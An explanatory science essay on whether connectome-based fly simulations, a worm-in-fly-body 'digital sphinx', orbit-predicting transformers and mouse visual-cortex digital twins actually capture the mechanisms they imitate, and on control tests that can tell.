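Most of what looks lifelike in the video happens after the third step. Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, coordinate the legs, and their designers had trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which are enough to predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a working model, but it means the quality of the walking is no evidence about the brain.

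Eon's team says they chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. They also fed simulated vision into the model, but call it somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. They warn against treating the result as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

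One obvious gap was the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, made with the Janelia research campus and others. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections. People have proofread the neurons on both sides of only about 40 percent of those connections.

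Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of simulated flies playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind these videos and found that most of the projects did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on a single track that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that trained a very flexible program on top of it or adjusted the connectome itself by training.

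A connectome also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Mineault's list of missing details includes the exact strength and delay of each synapse, the current it passes, and the electrical properties of each neuron. The review *Connectomes* describes a connectome-based simulation as "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state under assumed rules, and not a twin of the living brain. Builders have to fill the gaps, and training is the easiest way, but it can also compensate for a completely wrong brain model.

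### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), the neuroscientists Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington deliberately demonstrated this danger by connecting a worm's nervous system to a fly's body.

The worm is *C. elegans*, which has no legs. Signals from the simulated fly's body go through a trained network into a model of the worm's connectome, whose connections stay fixed. A second trained network translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team trained both networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reproducing the recorded leg movements of real flies. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg et al., 2025) had already shown that a trained network with no connectome could make a simulated fly walk and fly realistically.

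The sphinx learned to walk too. Minnick and colleagues say that its body "walked like a fly".

It is easy to see how the output network could manage this with help from almost any source. Suppose the network in the middle supplies two rhythms of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. An output network that can only multiply and add can turn them into a rhythm with any timing φ, because

```
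sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ · sin(ωt) + sin φ · cos(ωt)
```

A walking fly often swings three of its legs together and then the other three. The weights on the two rhythms are 1 and 0 for the first three legs, and −1 and 0 for the others. A leg that should move an eighth of a cycle earlier needs weights of 0.71 and 0.71. Either a worm's nervous system or a pair of pendulums could supply the two rhythms. The sphinx's output network is more flexible than this weighted sum, so it could probably work with signals much less suited to the task.

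Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. They wrote that the connectome's role "could be fulfilled equally well by a randomly connected RNN" (a recurrent neural network, whose connections form loops), because all the learning happens in the trained output network. They argue that training a model with many adjustable numbers to imitate behaviour will teach us little biology, even if some of its parts are realistic. They say a useful model must be built from detailed biological data and make predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

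The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews, all of which supported its warning and asked for more evidence. The first reviewer noted that the paper only asserted that a random network would do as well, and asked for a test of one. The reviewer also suggested shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with some other simple system, and asked how complex the modelled behaviour was, since reproducing a short stretch of behaviour may not be hard. The second reviewer asked how much the result depended on the wiring and the settings.

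The second and third reviewers also doubted that the sphinx was meaningless. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their nervous systems have to produce rhythms, and the trained network might have found a real rhythm generator and used it. The third reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to reproduce with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. This reviewer also asked how the authors could have discovered that their model was bad if they hadn't known it from the start, for example if they had used a fly's brain.

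We can partly answer this by comparing the model with rivals that we know are wrong. If the right wiring produces some behaviour with probability p, and wrong wirings produce it with probability q, seeing the behaviour multiplies the odds in favour of the right wiring by p/q. In Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test, this ratio was about 100. If a random network can make the fly's body walk as well as the worm's network does, the ratio for walking is 1, and we learn nothing about the worm's wiring from the walking. We won't know the ratio until someone tries a random network.

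Wiring can matter even when a model is trained. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller laid out like the fly's connectome. It learned from less experience than controllers with other layouts. This is some evidence that the fly's wiring suits its body, though the trained controller may use that wiring quite differently from how a fly does.

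### A fly without a trained interface

Minnick and colleagues ran the comparison the reviewers wanted, on a model with no trained parts. They used a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept all of Shiu's constants. Two handwritten rules connect the network to the body. One sets how fast the sensory neurons fire in response to smells and approaching objects. The other uses the leg motor neurons to set the fly's stride.

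This second rule also turns the fly towards or away from a smell. It multiplies the difference in smell between left and right by a number called the valence. The valence comes from the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. Some of its output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance, and the valence measures the balance between them.

The team released 20 simulated flies, one at a time, into nine arenas containing 32 sources of smell behind various walls. They then repeated the experiment with a rewired network, in which each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners.

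| What controlled the fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired network | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The measured wiring matters, but it contributes less than the table suggests. In another arena, the team fixed the valence at 1.44, about its usual value. Flies without a mushroom body then reached all three sources in every run, and rewired flies did so in 17 of 20 runs. A fixed valence of 0.7 worked just as well for the flies without a mushroom body. So for steering towards smells, the whole simulated brain only supplies a high enough valence, and the handwritten rule does the steering. Minnick and colleagues accept that their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

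The rewired network also failed because its mushroom body was barely active. In a run where the team recorded every neuron, only 2 percent of the mushroom body was active, compared with 77 percent for the measured wiring. The comparison therefore shows that the measured wiring carries activity to the mushroom body much better than a shuffled one does. Testing whether the exact pattern of connections matters beyond that would require a rewired network whose mushroom body is equally active.

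The tests outside the body are more demanding. The team picked 15 pathways whose effects on behaviour biologists already knew, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven of the pathways passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of the synapses onto its target. Nobody could read this short rule directly off the wiring diagram, and the team proposes testing it in flies.

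In one failure, the model's giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off, can't activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly, electrical synapses join the two cells, but the connectome shows only chemical synapses. When the team added a connection by hand to stand in for the electrical synapses, the pathway worked.

Steering shows how a handwritten rule can hide a failure. Eon's fly turns correctly when the neurons DNa01 and DNa02 fire, because Eon programmed the body to do so. Minnick and colleagues switched off all their turning rules and let the signals travel through the nerve cord to the leg motor neurons. In an otherwise silent network, both types turned the fly the wrong way. They seem to steer by reducing leg activity on one side, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. Once the smell neurons supplied some background activity, DNa01 turned the fly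 correctly from either side, but DNa02 did so only from the right.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

The fly models copy an animal's parts. Another approach is to copy only the behaviour, by training a network to predict what a system will do next and then asking what the network has learned about it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with planets, because we know the answer it should find. According to Newton, a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

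```
F = G m₁m₂ / r²
```

where G is a constant.

The team simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict their next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Someone could predict orbits this well without knowing about forces, as Kepler did with ellipses decades before Newton. To find out whether the transformer had learned about forces, the team trained it a little further on the true force on a planet at a few points, then looked at the forces it predicted at the rest. A network that already represented masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to learn a simple formula involving them.

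The transformer's answers were poor, even for our own solar system. The team then trained it on the strength of the force in many solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

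This is good evidence that the transformer had not organised what it learned around Newton's quantities, but weaker evidence about what it could have learned, because the comparison model was given the information that the transformer had to work out from the orbits.

A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could calculate the strength of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer two true values of the force from each test orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be calculated from the motion, and again got a nonsensical law.

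The method also needs someone to suggest a theory to test, so it can show that a network doesn't use Newton's quantities, but not what it uses instead. The team found a partial answer for the board game Othello by taking a network that had learned to predict legal moves and training it to draw the board. The network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently kept track of just enough of the position to predict legal moves.

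### Kepler or Newton?

An essay in The Transmitter argues that the orbit experiment is a warning to neuroscientists, because a network could predict recordings from the motor cortex very well without showing what the circuit computes. Later work suggests that what a network learns depends a lot on how it receives its data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how Vafa's team represented positions, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The transformer began training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. In its representation of the bins, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, which made it hard to measure the distances needed to calculate a force.

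Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the transformer could see. Newton's theory needs only two:

```
next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²
```

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. (The formula is approximate, but very accurate for short steps.)

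When the transformer saw only two positions, its activations contained an almost exact record of the force. When it saw 100, they contained a less exact record of the force but an almost exact one of the size and shape of the ellipse. The first kind of network was Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better predictions because a long stretch of orbit averages out the noise, while a calculation from two points does nothing to reduce it.

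Here the network that predicted more accurately was further from Newton's mechanism, so anyone looking for a theory of gravity would have picked the wrong network by comparing predictions. The Keplerian network still relied on a governing principle rather than a collection of tricks, since a lone planet does move in an ellipse. It would go wrong if a second star came near or a spacecraft fired its engine, because the path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with Newton's mechanism would cope reliably with situations unlike its training data.

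Their experiment was simpler than Vafa's. Each system had one planet, and the star's pull at a given distance was always the same, so the acceleration depended only on where the planet was. A network given just two positions can also do little except calculate something like a force. By restricting the input this way, the experimenters in effect steered the network toward a local law, which they could do because they knew one existed. Nobody knows which restriction to impose when modeling a brain.

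### A twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Models that reproduce behaviour have worked better in neuroscience than the orbit experiment might suggest. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. Researchers call such a model a digital twin when they fit it to a particular animal.

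The twin has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to estimate what it can see, and another tracks whether the mouse is running and how wide its pupils are. A large core turns the video into visual features. The last part predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features at one place in the image. The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. To make a twin of a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts.

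They scored predictions by their correlation with the recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, which is below 1 because neurons are noisy. With the shared core, twins of new mice scored above 0.65 on new videos after less than 30 minutes of recording. Models trained on each mouse separately needed more than an hour to do the same.

In a harder test, the team trained every part of the model on natural videos, then showed the mice images unlike anything in the training data: drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving dots and patterns of noise. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video, its twin scored more than 0.55 on drifting stripes, again needing far less data than a model trained on that mouse alone. If the network had only memorised typical sequences of natural images, it should have done much worse.

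A digital twin lets researchers try far more images than they could show an animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a predictive model to search for images that should excite a given neuron strongly. For some neurons, the relevant part of the image had two areas, one that had to contain a particular pattern and another that could vary a good deal. In one analysis, the researchers tested 10,000 pieces of natural images on each neuron in the model. Showing that many to a living mouse, at half a second each, would take almost an hour and a half for a single neuron. The researchers then checked in live mice how the neurons responded to images chosen with the model. They also found the same kind of varied images with the digital twin.

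These experiments are strong evidence that the twin accurately describes what the neurons respond to. The twin also provides some information about their wiring, since Wang and colleagues report that other studies used it successfully to predict which neurons connect to each other. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to natural videos are more likely to be connected, both within and between visual areas.

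But the twin doesn't contain those connections. Each simulated neuron gets its activity from the core, and none sends signals to any other. If we delete one, the predictions for the rest stay unchanged, whatever would happen in a mouse. We can trust the twin to predict how a neuron will respond when the picture changes, but not when we silence the neuron next to it. Shiu's model does make useful predictions about silencing neurons, although it doesn't include the images that a fly sees.

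### Checks that a wrong mechanism would fail

It is therefore more useful to identify changes whose effects the model should predict correctly, and then make those changes, because whether the model has the right mechanism is too broad a question to test.

Removing a part is the most direct test, but it needs a control. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, a fly without its mushroom body reached none of the three sources in any of 20 runs. By itself this proves little, because removing any 4,608 neurons might stop a fly from finding food. So the team removed 4,608 neurons at random, and those flies still reached 2.55 of the three sources on average. The mushroom body was therefore doing something that most groups of neurons of the same size don't. (Jonas and Kording's chip is a reminder that this still doesn't tell us what.)

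Replaying a fly's recorded movements tests whether it uses its senses. Minnick and colleagues turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and made the body repeat the commands from an earlier run, ignoring the brain. It reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent when the brain was in control from the same starting position, so the flies were correcting their course as they went. Removing sensory input would also be a good test for the Beat Saber fly. If it has mostly memorised one track, it should play that track nearly as well with its eyes covered.

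The last check is to change the conditions in a way that should make the behaviour disappear. Real flies learn to avoid a smell that is paired with punishment. The punishment signal weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, but only those of neurons the smell has activated. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their model. Before training, every simulated fly reached the source of the smell. After training with the smell paired with the punishment signal, none of the 20 did, and they turned away from it, as real trained flies do.

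The team then gave another 20 flies the punishment signal without the smell. These flies should have learned nothing about the smell, but they avoided it too. In the model, about two thirds of the neurons that are supposed to respond to particular smells were active all the time, because a loop of excitatory connections kept them firing. The punishment signal therefore weakened their synapses whether or not there was a smell. In a real fly, only 5 to 10 percent of these neurons respond to any one smell. When the team reduced one class of synapses in the loop to 15 percent of their strength, the flies given only the punishment signal all went to the source of the smell, and the flies trained with both the signal and the smell still avoided it. Without the punishment-only group, the two versions of the model would have looked equally good.
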